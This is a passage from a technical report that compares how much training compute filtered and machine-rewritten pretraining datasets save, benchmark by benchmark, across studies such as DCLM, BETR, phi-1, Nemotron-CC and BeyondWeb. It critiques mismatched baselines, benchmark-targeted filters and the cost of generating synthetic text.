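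The same paper similarly claims that DCLM-Baseline beats Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU with 7 times less compute. However, Llama 2 7B has the higher average across all 53 tasks, 34.1 to 31.8.

The paper's matched runs support a more modest claim, that DCLM-Baseline's multiplier over FineWeb-Edu on Core is more than 2. DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1 with 138 billion tokens, while FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 with 276 billion. The matched runs also give differences in score between filtered and unfiltered text, but no multiplier for that gain.

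### BETR: multipliers over the same pool

Researchers at Apple later measured that multiplier while testing their own filter, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which openly targets benchmarks. Earlier teams had done so indirectly, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Li and colleagues, for instance, chose their positive examples by trying out candidates and checking the scores.

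The method embeds a sample of 10 million web pages and more than 14,000 practice questions from ten benchmarks, then ranks the pages by their similarity to each question. A page's score is its best rank across all the questions, so a page that closely resembles one question scores higher than a page that vaguely resembles many. A fastText classifier learns to recognise the top tenth of the sample and then scores the whole pool. Even the selected pages are only moderately similar to the questions, and the team used no test questions to select them.

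The team applied BETR to two pools, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC, and trained more than 500 models in all, with budgets of about 10^19 to 10^22 operations. DCLM-RefinedWeb has 24 trillion tokens of web text that has passed through cleaning rules. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages. Every filter kept 10% of the tokens, except Nemotron-CC's own high-quality selection, which the team used whole.

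On the average score across the ten benchmarks, BETR's compute multiplier over no filtering was 4.7 on both pools. Its multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8 on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC, where the team retrained DCLM's classifier for the new pool. The 2.1 in the paper's abstract equals the geometric mean of 1.8 and 2.5.

These figures imply a multiplier of about 4.7 / 1.8 = 2.6 for DCLM-Baseline over its own unfiltered pool, because BETR needs 4.7 times less compute than no filtering and 1.8 times less than DCLM-Baseline. The division may not be exact, since each published figure is an average of ratios, but the appendix also lists a directly calculated value of 2.6. For DCLM's filter on Nemotron-CC, both methods give 1.9. The high-quality subset that Nemotron-CC's developers selected from their own pool has a multiplier of 1.7.

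The dataset that supposedly saved a factor of 6.6 against Llama 3 saves a factor of 2.6 when the model, training recipe and text source are held fixed. The two numbers have different baselines and measures, so the smaller one does not correct the larger, but it measures what most readers of the larger one want to know.

BETR's 4.7 comes from a filter built with the same ten benchmarks used to evaluate it. A second version, built from 39 other benchmarks and tested on the original ten, had multipliers over no filtering of 3.1 on one pool and 3.0 on the other. These are about 1.2 and 1.6 times DCLM-Baseline's 2.6 and 1.9, compared with 1.8 and 2.5 times for the version built from the test benchmarks. Much of BETR's advantage over the older filter therefore comes from selecting data to match the tests. These multipliers are averages, and results vary widely between benchmarks. The best retention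 rate also changes with scale.

The team's 7-billion-parameter runs allow a check at a fixed model size. DCLM-Baseline scored 61.0% after 140 billion tokens. Interpolating between the two unfiltered runs from the previous section gives a token multiplier of 3.9 with the corrected Chinchilla exponent, or 4.8 if each doubling of tokens adds an equal gain. Both are well above the compute multiplier of 2.6, and BETR shows the same mismatch. The estimates agree better when the two filters are compared with each other. DCLM-Baseline reached 64.8% after 1.4 trillion tokens, so BETR's 62.3% after 140 billion implies a multiplier of 1.8 to 2.2 over DCLM-Baseline, close to the published 1.8.

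### What the baselines already contain

Every multiplier measured against DCLM-RefinedWeb excludes the gains from good text extraction, deduplication and simple filtering rules, because both datasets in the comparison use these steps.

The method used to extract text from web pages alone matters about as much as the best classifier. Many older datasets used the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies for each page. Li and colleagues ran two better extraction programs on the original web pages, applied the same rules to all three versions and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters. The Core score was 20.7 with the ready-made text and 24.1 or 24.5 with the newly extracted text, a gain of more than 3 points, compared with the 2.7 points that fastText added at the same scale.

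In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) built a complete processing pipeline at the company BluBridge and measured its stages with a 530-million-parameter model. The average score over nine benchmarks was 41.2 after extraction, 42.4 after rule-based filtering, 45.5 after deduplication and 48.2 after classification. Classification accounted for 2.8 points of the 7-point gain. Comparing the finished dataset with freshly extracted text would therefore give a much larger multiplier than comparing it with the deduplicated version.

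Cleaning steps can also make a dataset worse. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all crawls, starting with the newest, but abandoned the method. It deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained from a 2013 crawl, and another on 171 billion tokens of the text deleted from that crawl, after removing duplicates within it. The model trained on the deleted text performed better. The remaining pages contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because useful pages tended to stay online and the procedure had kept only their later copies.

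The rules the team finally added to FineWeb were mild by comparison. The team measured more than 50 properties of web pages, derived 16 candidate rules and kept three. Together, these three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1% in runs of 28 billion tokens.

### Newer filters

Several later datasets try to improve quality without discarding nine tenths of the text. *GneissWeb* (Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM dataset that keeps about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The filter combines two fastText classifiers with checks on readability and on how a page breaks up into tokens. Its thresholds vary by subject because good medical or scientific pages are often hard to read. Models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens, scored an average of 2.73 percentage points higher with GneissWeb than with FineWeb on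 11 benchmarks, and 1.75 points higher on a wider set of 20. The paper does not convert either lead into an effective-token multiplier.

*CuraWeb* (2026) added model-based filters to a rule-based pipeline, which left benchmark scores about the same but doubled the amount of text it kept. The multiplier per token in that experiment is close to 1, and the only benefit is the additional text.

FLUX improves on DCLM in both respects, according to its developers. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from each pipeline. The DCLM model finished with an average of 50.5% on nine benchmarks, and the FLUX model passed that score after 39 billion tokens, a multiplier of about 1.5. The FLUX score comes from partway through a run, so the true multiplier may be somewhat higher. However, FLUX keeps a page if either of two classifiers selects it, and one is a BETR classifier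 built from the practice questions of all nine test benchmarks. As with BETR, some of the lead probably comes from selecting pages that resemble the test questions. The abstract also reports a lead on MMLU, but the gap, 32.14% to 31.98%, is far smaller than the normal variation between runs.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* feeds each page to a small existing language model, records which neurons respond most strongly in each layer, and selects pages whose pattern resembles that of benchmark questions. The paper reports average compute multipliers of 1.27 to 2.42 over random selection, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and BETR. The average scores suggest that 2.42 is the multiplier over random selection and 1.27 is the multiplier over BETR.

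That would put BETR at about 1.9 times random selection, far below the 4.7 its developers found. Differences in setup could explain the gap. The newer paper tested a single small scale and kept 20% of its pool, while BETR's developers kept 10%. It also selected text for one benchmark at a time and trained a separate model on each selection. When it merged equal shares of BETR's six selections into one dataset, the resulting model averaged 44.4%, slightly worse than the 44.9% for random text. BETR's developers had found that targeting all benchmarks together worked best, but they scored each page against all the questions at once rather than merging separate lists. The newer method did better than BETR in the merged test, although its lead over random selection shrank from 4.9 points to 3.6.

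At this scale, selecting the data takes nearly as long as training on it. Recording the neuron patterns for the whole pool took 192 hours on H100 chips, and one training run would take about 216 hours at the speeds that Li and colleagues list. Including selection time reduces a multiplier of 2.42 over random text to about 1.3 for a single run. The multiplier rises back toward 2.42 only when several runs share the recorded patterns, which do not depend on the benchmark.

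The largest recent figure comes from the least controlled comparison. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose second stage of pretraining normally uses 2 trillion tokens. The model's developers replaced the web text in the mix with a filtered subset and ran the stage for only 200 billion tokens. The shorter run matched the normal one on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and closed most of the gap on MMLU itself. The paper describes this as keeping most of the gain with about a tenth of the tokens.

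Turning that into a multiplier would require a run on 200 billion tokens of the ordinary mix, with the same starting point and learning-rate schedule. If most of the second stage's benefit comes early, a run that short might have kept most of the gain even with ordinary text. The comparison is also biased against the filter, because the shorter run included less code and mathematics, which the filter did not touch.

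### The multipliers side by side

Figures marked "derived" in the table are calculated from published scores and do not appear in the papers. The compute multipliers for DCLM and BETR are averages over budgets from 10^19 to 10^22 operations and provide little evidence about much larger runs. Mohri and colleagues repeated a small pool of text many times and found that the unfiltered text went from the worst dataset to the best as compute grew.

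| Curated text | Baseline | Scale | Measure | Multiplier | Matched comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix | 1.71B parameters; 38B and 300B tokens | MMLU | 7.9 (tokens) | Yes, but with scores from unfinished runs |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | 1.71B parameters; 38B and 350B tokens | MMLU | At least 9.2 (tokens, derived) | Yes, but with one score from an unfinished run |
| DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | 6.9B parameters; 138B and 276B tokens | Core, 22 tasks | More than 2 (tokens, derived) | Yes |
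| DCLM-Baseline | DCLM-RefinedWeb | 10^19 to 10^22 operations | Ten benchmarks | 2.6 (compute; derived and also published) | Yes |
| DCLM's filter on Nemotron-CC | Nemotron-CC | 10^19 to 10^22 operations | Ten benchmarks | 1.9 (compute; derived and also published) | Yes |
| BETR | DCLM-RefinedWeb; Nemotron-CC | 10^19 to 10^22 operations | Ten benchmarks | 4.7 on both (compute) | Yes, but the filter targets the tests |
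| BETR, aimed at 39 other benchmarks | DCLM-RefinedWeb; Nemotron-CC | 10^19 to 10^22 operations | Ten benchmarks | 3.1; 3.0 (compute) | Yes |
| BETR | DCLM's filter on the same two pools | 10^19 to 10^22 operations | Ten benchmarks | 1.8; 2.5 (compute) | Yes, but the filter targets the tests |
| Neuron-based selection | Random text, FineWeb-Edu classifier, BETR | 1.2B parameters; 30B tokens | Six benchmarks | 1.27 to 2.42 (compute) | Yes, but the filter targets the tests |
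| FLUX | DCLM pipeline | 3B parameters; 39B and 60B tokens | Nine benchmarks | 1.5 (tokens) | Yes, but one classifier targets the tests |
| DCLM-Baseline with code and mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 7B and 8B parameters; 2.6T and 15T tokens | MMLU, 63.7% and 66.2% | 6.6 (compute) | No, and the scores are unequal |
| DCLM-Baseline | Llama 2 7B | 7B parameters; 276B and 2T tokens | MMLU, 50.8% and 45.8% | 7 (compute) | No, and the scores are unequal |
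| Second-stage mix with filtered web text | Ordinary second-stage mix | 30B parameters; 200B and 2T tokens | MMLU-Pro and MMLU | About 10 (tokens) | No, and the MMLU scores are unequal |

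## How much do textbook-style and rewritten texts gain?

Developers also use language models to write new textbook-style training text or to rewrite web pages as clearer prose or questions and answers. In matched comparisons, mixing rewritten text into web text usually saves tokens. The multiplier is roughly 1.5 to 3 when the baseline is already filtered, and 5 to 10 when it is barely cleaned. Results for textbook-style text are weaker. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the text.

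### The phi models

Much of the interest in textbook-style text goes back to phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for writing Python code. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft trained it on about 7 billion tokens (*Textbooks Are All You Need*, 2023). Some 6 billion were public code that a classifier had rated as educational. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated the rest, just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. They trained the model on about eight passes through the code and textbooks, some 51 billion tokens in total, and then briefly on the exercises.

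Phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a special prompt. Dividing StarCoder's 1 trillion tokens by the 7 billion in phi-1's dataset gives an apparent multiplier of 143, but dividing by the 51 billion tokens phi-1 was trained on, counting repeats, gives 20.

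*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to common sense and general knowledge. Its model, phi-1.5, has the same size and architecture as phi-1, and was trained on phi-1's data plus about 20 billion tokens of new machine-written text. Training ran for 150 billion tokens, including about six passes over the new text. Phi-1.5 scored higher than Meta's Llama 2 7B on WinoGrande (73.4% vs. 69.1%) but lower on MMLU (37.6% vs. 45.3%).

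Neither phi model gives a usable multiplier. StarCoder and Llama 2 differ from the phi models in size, training recipe and purpose. For example, phi-1 handles only Python, while many of its competitors cover several programming languages. Microsoft also withheld some details of how it generated the text, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment with a proper baseline. Because the models read a small dataset many times, the token count also depends on whether one counts each token once or every time a model reads it.

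In a fairer comparison, Gunasekar and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on the code before and after filtering. The unfiltered version levelled off at 12.19% on HumanEval, even after about 200 billion tokens. The filtered version reached 17.68% after 36,000 training steps, or about 75 billion tokens. The filter's multiplier is therefore more than 2.6 on this test. Adding the textbooks raised the score to 20.12%, which is only four more problems out of 164.

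The exercises made the largest difference. Before training on them, the full-size phi-1 solved 29% of HumanEval, and training on their 180 million tokens added more than 20 points. That would give a very large multiplier, but only on tests like HumanEval, where the task is the same as in the exercises: writing a short function from a description.

### Microsoft's reply on contamination

When training text resembles a test, the test's answers may have leaked into it. Gunasekar and colleagues checked for this in three ways. They first searched for 13-word sequences shared by HumanEval and the exercises, and found four matches, all harmless.

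"Textbooks Are All You Need" also tests phi-1 on 50 unusual problems written by a separate team that had no access to the training exercises. GPT-4 graded the solutions. The paper describes phi-1's score as significantly higher than StarCoder's, but its table gives 52% for phi-1 and 51% for StarCoder. On HumanEval, the same table gives 51% and 34%. The grading methods differ, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but the results on the new problems give little support for a large lead.

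In the third and most informative test, the team removed exercises that resembled HumanEval problems in meaning or structure and retrained the model. With up to 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises removed, it still solved 45.1% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 41.5% for StarCoder with its special prompt. Near-copies of test problems therefore cannot explain most of phi-1's score.

In the same experiment, however, phi-1 outperformed StarCoder only on problems similar to its exercises. By the strictest definition of a close match, 71 HumanEval problems had one among the exercises. The original phi-1 solved 81.7% of these, and StarCoder solved 57.7%. On the other 93 problems, phi-1 solved 26.9% and StarCoder 29.0%. Nearly matching a model 12 times its size on unfamiliar problems is still impressive.

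### Rewriting C4

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a model rephrase existing text. Because the facts came from the source text, a small open model, Mistral 7B, could replace GPT-3.5. It rewrote passages of up to 300 tokens from C4 in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. The team mixed original and rewritten text in equal parts and trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens.

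The paper reports that training on the mixture takes 3 times less compute, or 5 times less data, than training on C4 alone. At a fixed model size, the first figure is an ordinary token multiplier. The second appears to count only human-written text. A model given 35 billion tokens of C4, plus a question-and-answer version of them, scored higher on average than a model given all 170 billion tokens of C4. The first model needed 4.9 times less human-written text, but it still trained on 150 billion tokens.

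Other measures of the same models give very different multipliers. On the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, the model trained on the mixture had a lower loss after 10 billion tokens than the C4 model had after 150 billion, which implies a multiplier of at least 15. On held-out text from C4, the mixture model had a slightly higher loss than the C4 model, so the multiplier is below 1. Maini and colleagues argue that C4 is an unfair test because the C4 model trained on nothing else. Their argument is reasonable, but the Pile includes question-and-answer forums, which favour the mixture for a similar reason.

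The benchmark gain is hard to convert into a number of tokens. On eight general tasks, models trained on half of C4 averaged 47.4% and models trained on all of it averaged 47.3%, while those trained on the mixture averaged 49.4%. If doubling the text doesn't improve the baseline, its curve never reaches the mixture's score. The gain is also uneven across tasks. Leaving out TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, cuts the mixture's lead over half of C4 from 2.0 to 1.4 points.

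### Rewritten text works best in a mixture

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta (2025) directly compared textbook-style and rewritten text in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The baseline was Common Crawl text processed through a standard pipeline without quality filtering. Mistral 7B generated three alternatives: web pages rewritten in polished English, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and ten-chapter textbooks. For each textbook, it drafted an outline from a web page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. The team measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 kinds of English text from the Pile.

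Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone "at larger data budgets". The longest runs used 200 billion tokens, but the paper's curves extend to 8 trillion. To check its formula, the team fitted it to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the losses at 200 billion, with an average error of 0.41%. Even an error this small matters for a multiplier extrapolated to 8 trillion tokens.

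Textbooks helped much less. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and its advantage seemed to shrink as models grew. A mixture with two thirds textbooks stayed behind web text. In a finer search, the best share of polished rewriting was about 30% at every scale tested, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small models and short runs. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani et al., 2026) also found that mixtures beat either kind of text alone.

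These results are difficult to express as a value per token. If a web token counts as 1 and a mixture with one third rewritten text has a multiplier of 5, each rewritten token must be worth 13, because two thirds of 1 plus one third of 13 equals 5. For a multiplier of 10, it must be worth 28. But a dataset of only rewritten tokens is worth no more than ordinary web text. The gain comes from mixing the two, probably because rewritten text is clear but uniform, while raw pages supply rare words, odd formats and errors that the model also has to predict.

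### Gains over text that is already filtered

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested what rewriting adds to data that has already been filtered, using models of 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Replacing low-quality pages with Wikipedia-style versions written by Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 52.5% to 54.0%. In a second comparison, the baseline contained eight copies of each high-quality page. Replacing four of the copies with summaries, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs raised the average from 55.8% to 56.7%.

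Su and colleagues did not convert these gains into tokens, and their published runs all have the same length. A rough estimate is possible using the BETR study, in which 7-billion-parameter models gained 2.2 points per doubling of unfiltered tokens and 1.1 points per doubling of DCLM-Baseline tokens. The first rate gives a multiplier of about 1.6 for rewriting low-quality pages, and the second gives about 1.7 for replacing repeated pages. The two studies used different benchmarks and run lengths, so these figures are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates. On MMLU alone, rewriting the low-quality pages lowered the score from 48.2% to 47.1%, and Su and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced errors.

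In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) used a stronger baseline, the top tenth of a web pool as ranked by DCLM's classifier. They used reinforcement learning to train a small, 1-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages, rewarding it for improving a page while keeping its meaning, structure and length. They rewrote the whole pool with this model, selected the best rewrites with the same classifier, and mixed them with an equal amount of filtered human text.

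Yu and Xiong's mixture raised the Core score of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 56 billion tokens, from 35.4 to 36.7. The baseline reached only 35.6 even after training on 85 billion tokens, so the multiplier is more than 1.5. Part of this gain comes from avoiding repetition, because the baseline read its 14 billion tokens almost six times in the longer run. But Yu and Xiong also report that, at 1.4 billion parameters, their mixture beat human text filtered from a pool four times as large. The paper's own "2-3×" figure is the size of the final training set relative to the filtered human text in it, not the multiplier calculated here.

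In the same test, Wikipedia-style rewriting by the method of Maini and colleagues scored 34.0, below the baseline of 35.4. The method had saved a factor of 3 over C4, but these scores put its multiplier over well-filtered text below 1, at least in this style.

### BeyondWeb, a vendor's result

The largest figure for a big model comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained up to 7.7 times faster on BeyondWeb text than on open web data. The model needed 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb text to match the average score on 14 benchmarks reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web dataset. It needed 66.2 billion to match Nemotron-CC's best rewritten text, a multiplier of 2.7.

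DatologyAI rewrote pages that its own filter had selected from DCLM, while the RedPajama baseline had no comparable filter. The 7.7 figure therefore reflects both filtering and rewriting. The 2.7 figure better measures the company's rewriting method because Nemotron-CC's text also came from selected pages, though they were selected differently.

Smaller experiments in the same paper hold the source fixed. A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 45.5% after training on 10 billion filtered tokens twice. Replacing the second pass with a rewritten version of the same text raised the average to 49.2%, while training once on 20 billion different tokens gave only 46.2%. This is good evidence that rewriting can help beyond filtering and beyond having more text. The effect is much larger than Nemotron-CC's, and the company reporting it has a commercial interest in the result.

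In the 8-billion-parameter comparison, textbook-style text did better than Kang and colleagues' results would suggest. A mixture with 40% Cosmopedia, a public collection of machine-written textbooks, blog posts and stories, averaged 58.6%, against 56.6% for RedPajama and 63.7% for BeyondWeb. Cosmopedia's lead over RedPajama levelled off during training, while BeyondWeb's kept growing. *BeyondWeb* attributes the levelling off to Cosmopedia's uniform style, but repetition may also have contributed, because training went through Cosmopedia's 27 billion tokens more than twice.

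### Recent work with scarce text

The 2026 work on machine-written text that has clear multipliers uses much less human text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* gives a 300-million-parameter model only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited compute. It measures loss on ordinary web text, which avoids the bias towards question-and-answer formats. Simple rephrasing cut the human text needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.48. Joining 32 rewritten versions of a page into one long document raised the factor to 1.64, and inserting explanations into the page raised it to 1.80. Like the 5 for C4, these factors count only human text, although the model reads far more machine-written text.

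*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) finds that organising machine-written material as whole textbooks improves a late stage of pretraining in two model settings. But each model was trained only once, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

The table lists the multipliers from this section's matched comparisons. Those marked "derived" are calculated from published scores.

| Text | Baseline | Model and training tokens | Measure | Multiplier |
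|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1's filtered code | The same code, unfiltered | 350M parameters; 75B and 200B | HumanEval | More than 2.6 (derived) |
| Half rewritten, half C4 | C4 | 1.3B; up to 300B | Pile loss and 13 tasks | 3; 5 in human text |
| One third rewritten, two thirds web | Common Crawl without quality filtering | Up to 3B; up to 200B, then extrapolated | Loss on 15 kinds of text | 5 to 10 |
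| Nemotron-CC, low-quality pages rewritten | The original pages | 8B; 1T | Ten benchmarks | About 1.6 (derived, rough) |
| Nemotron-CC, rewritten text in place of repeats | Eight copies of good pages | 8B; 1T | Ten benchmarks | About 1.7 (derived, rough) |
| RePro mixture | DCLM-filtered text | 2.8B; 56B and 85B | Core | More than 1.5 (derived) |
| BeyondWeb (vendor) | RedPajama | 8B; 23B and 180B | 14 benchmarks | 7.7 |
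| BeyondWeb (vendor) | Nemotron-CC's rewritten text | 8B; 66B and 180B | 14 benchmarks | 2.7 |
| Megadocs | The same web text, not rewritten | 300M; 200M human tokens | Loss on web text | 1.48 to 1.80 in human text |

### Knowledge passed on from the writer model

A filter only selects text already in the pool, but a writer model can add what it learned from its own training text, which the multiplier does not count. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the writers in DatologyAI's experiments, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The small models that learned from its output were trained on 20 billion, 750 times fewer.

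This is most obvious for textbooks, because the writer has to supply the content. Even so, phi-1 scored higher on HumanEval than its teacher, GPT-3.5, which scored 47%.

The evidence is mixed on whether rewriting adds information. Maini and colleagues compared 1,000 passages with their rewritten versions and found them very similar in meaning, which they take as a sign that the rewriting model added no information. But their measure represents each passage as a list of numbers, which a single corrected fact would hardly change. They also suggest that the large gain on TruthfulQA arose because the model may have corrected misconceptions while rephrasing, which would mean it passed on some of its own knowledge.

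*BeyondWeb* instead varied the model that wrote the training text. Of four writing models, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text, but all four results were within one percentage point of each other. Increasing the writing model's size from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters added only 0.4 points. Kang and colleagues similarly found that Llama 3 70B was no better than the 8-billion-parameter version at writing training text, and was worse for polished rewriting. These results suggest that the benefit doesn't come mainly from the writing model's knowledge, since more capable models should then have had a clear advantage.

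Machine-written summaries draw their content from the source text. Models trained on a mixture that included them averaged 46.7%, almost the same as the 47.1% for Cosmopedia. Denser text may therefore explain much of the gain from textbook-style data.

In all of these experiments, the model that writes the synthetic text was trained on text outside the new model's training pool. In one of DatologyAI's tests, the writer model was given half of each paragraph and continued it. A model trained on the resulting dataset scored the same as one trained on a dataset with twice as much human text. The paper acknowledges that the writer model may have added knowledge from its own training. A clean test would train the writer model on the same limited pool as the new model.

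The source of the gain matters when someone treats the multiplier as a property of the text, though it hardly matters to a developer who has a good writer model. Rewriting that cuts the training tokens a small model needs by a factor of 3 might cut them much less for a model that already has as much knowledge as the writer model.

### Counting the cost of writing

A token multiplier counts only the tokens the new model trains on, so it leaves out the compute used to produce them. A compute multiplier should include it, and Maini and colleagues give enough detail to calculate it. Their rewriting model produced 3 million tokens an hour on one A100, an Nvidia chip. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 64 of these chips processed 500,000 tokens a second, or 28 million tokens an hour per chip. Generating a token therefore took more than nine times as much chip time as training on one.

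Suppose the token multiplier is 3, so that 100 billion tokens of the mixture match 300 billion tokens of C4. The C4 run takes about 10,700 GPU-hours at this speed, although the paper's own figure is 6,000. Training on the mixture takes 3,600 GPU-hours, and generating its machine-written half, 50 billion tokens, takes another 16,700. The compute multiplier is then 10,700 / (3,600 + 16,700), or about 0.5, which means the mixture requires almost twice as much compute as C4.

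| Case | Training on C4 | Training on the mixture | Writing | Token multiplier | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing not counted | 10,700 | 3,600 | – | 3 | 3.0 |
| One training run | 10,700 | 3,600 | 16,700 | 3 | 0.5 |
| One run, with a writer three times as fast | 10,700 | 3,600 | 5,600 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Ten runs that share the text | 106,700 | 35,600 | 16,700 | 3 | 2.0 |

The compute figures are in GPU-hours. The faster generation speed in the third row is realistic, since Maini and colleagues reached it with a 1.8-billion-parameter model whose text worked about as well in a small test. The last row also applies to a single training run of a model ten times as large, if the multiplier stays at 3 and training time grows in proportion to model size.

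Filtering the output increases the compute needed for each usable token. Yu and Xiong rewrote a pool of 144 billion tokens to obtain the 14 billion they used for the larger model. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so rewriting the pool with their 1-billion-parameter model took roughly 5.8 × 10^20 operations. Training the 2.8-billion-parameter model took 9.4 × 10^20. Including the rewriting lowers the guaranteed saving from a factor of 1.5 to about 0.9, so it is unclear whether the method saved any compute in a single run.

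NVIDIA's rewriting model generated more than 1.8 trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC. This took about 4.3 × 10^22 operations, excluding those used to process the source pages. That is nearly as many as training one of the paper's 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. NVIDIA published the dataset, so other developers can train on the text without generating it again.

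## Does the multiplier depend on the benchmark?

The multiplier depends on the benchmark, often more than on the filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* lists a separate compute multiplier for each of its ten benchmarks. On the Nemotron-CC pool, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) has an average multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered text. With the same selected text and models, the multiplier is 10.4 on ARC-Easy, 9.5 on PIQA, 5.2 on MMLU, 2.8 on WebQuestions and 1.8 on WinoGrande.

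The table gives these figures with those for three filters on the other pool, DCLM-RefinedWeb. All are multipliers over the unfiltered pool.

| Benchmark | What it tests | BETR, Nemotron-CC | BETR, DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks, DCLM-RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline, DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 10.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 10.2 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 9.5 | 9.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
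| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 8.2 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| MMLU | 57 school and professional subjects | 5.2 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a story passage | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| WebQuestions | Short factual questions | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | Most plausible continuation | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
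| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Average score | | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Chance cannot explain the whole spread in multipliers, although WebQuestions and WinoGrande are the noisiest of the ten benchmarks. The two ARC tests and PIQA have the three highest multipliers in both BETR columns, which come from separate sets of models.

The BETR paper suggests that selection helps most when the information a test requires is in identifiable documents. For example, a page explaining photosynthesis helps with school science, and a classifier can find such pages. But almost any prose exercises the skill of working out what a pronoun refers to, so no particular pages are worth selecting for it.

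This explanation fits ARC and WinoGrande but not TriviaQA and WebQuestions, which depend on knowledge at least as much as ARC does yet have low multipliers. Perhaps trivia covers so many subjects that no recognisable kind of page holds the answers, but nobody has measured how concentrated the relevant text is for each test. PIQA's multiplier is harder to explain by the test alone. On DCLM-RefinedWeb it is 9.7 when the selection targets PIQA, 1.0 with DCLM's filter and 0.5 when BETR targets the 39 other benchmarks. Evidently, pages useful for PIQA exist and a classifier can find them, but filters built for other purposes discard them.

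### Where filtering gains nothing

The version of BETR aimed at other benchmarks has multipliers below 1 on PIQA and HellaSwag in both pools. The lowest is 0.4, on PIQA with Nemotron-CC, where filtering more than doubles the compute needed. Nemotron-CC's own high-quality selection has a multiplier of 0.7 on LAMBADA.

Long runs at a fixed model size show the same pattern in plain scores. After 1.4 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 63.1% on MMLU, compared with 54.6% for one trained on the unfiltered pool. On four other tests, it did no better:

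- HellaSwag: 60.4% with the filter, 60.5% without
- PIQA: 80.3% and 80.7%
- TriviaQA: 43.4% and 43.8%
- WebQuestions: 24.4% and 25.6%

Each of these gaps is smaller than one standard deviation across repeated runs, so the filter probably had no effect on these test scores rather than harming them.

Shorter training runs make it possible to calculate a token multiplier for the same filter. On ARC-Easy, the model scored 79.4% after 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline and 77.8% after 1.4 trillion unfiltered tokens, so the multiplier is above 10. On PIQA, it scored 77.7% after 140 billion filtered tokens and 78.2% after 140 billion unfiltered tokens, so the multiplier is at or slightly below 1.

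### Aiming at one test

BETR also built ten datasets, each targeting a single benchmark, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of each. Every dataset gave the best or tied-best score on its own target. On eight targets, the score exceeded the unfiltered model's score after 1.4 trillion tokens, which implies a token multiplier above 10, although the margin on WebQuestions could be due to chance. On the other two, MMLU and WinoGrande, the score was within two points of the unfiltered model's.

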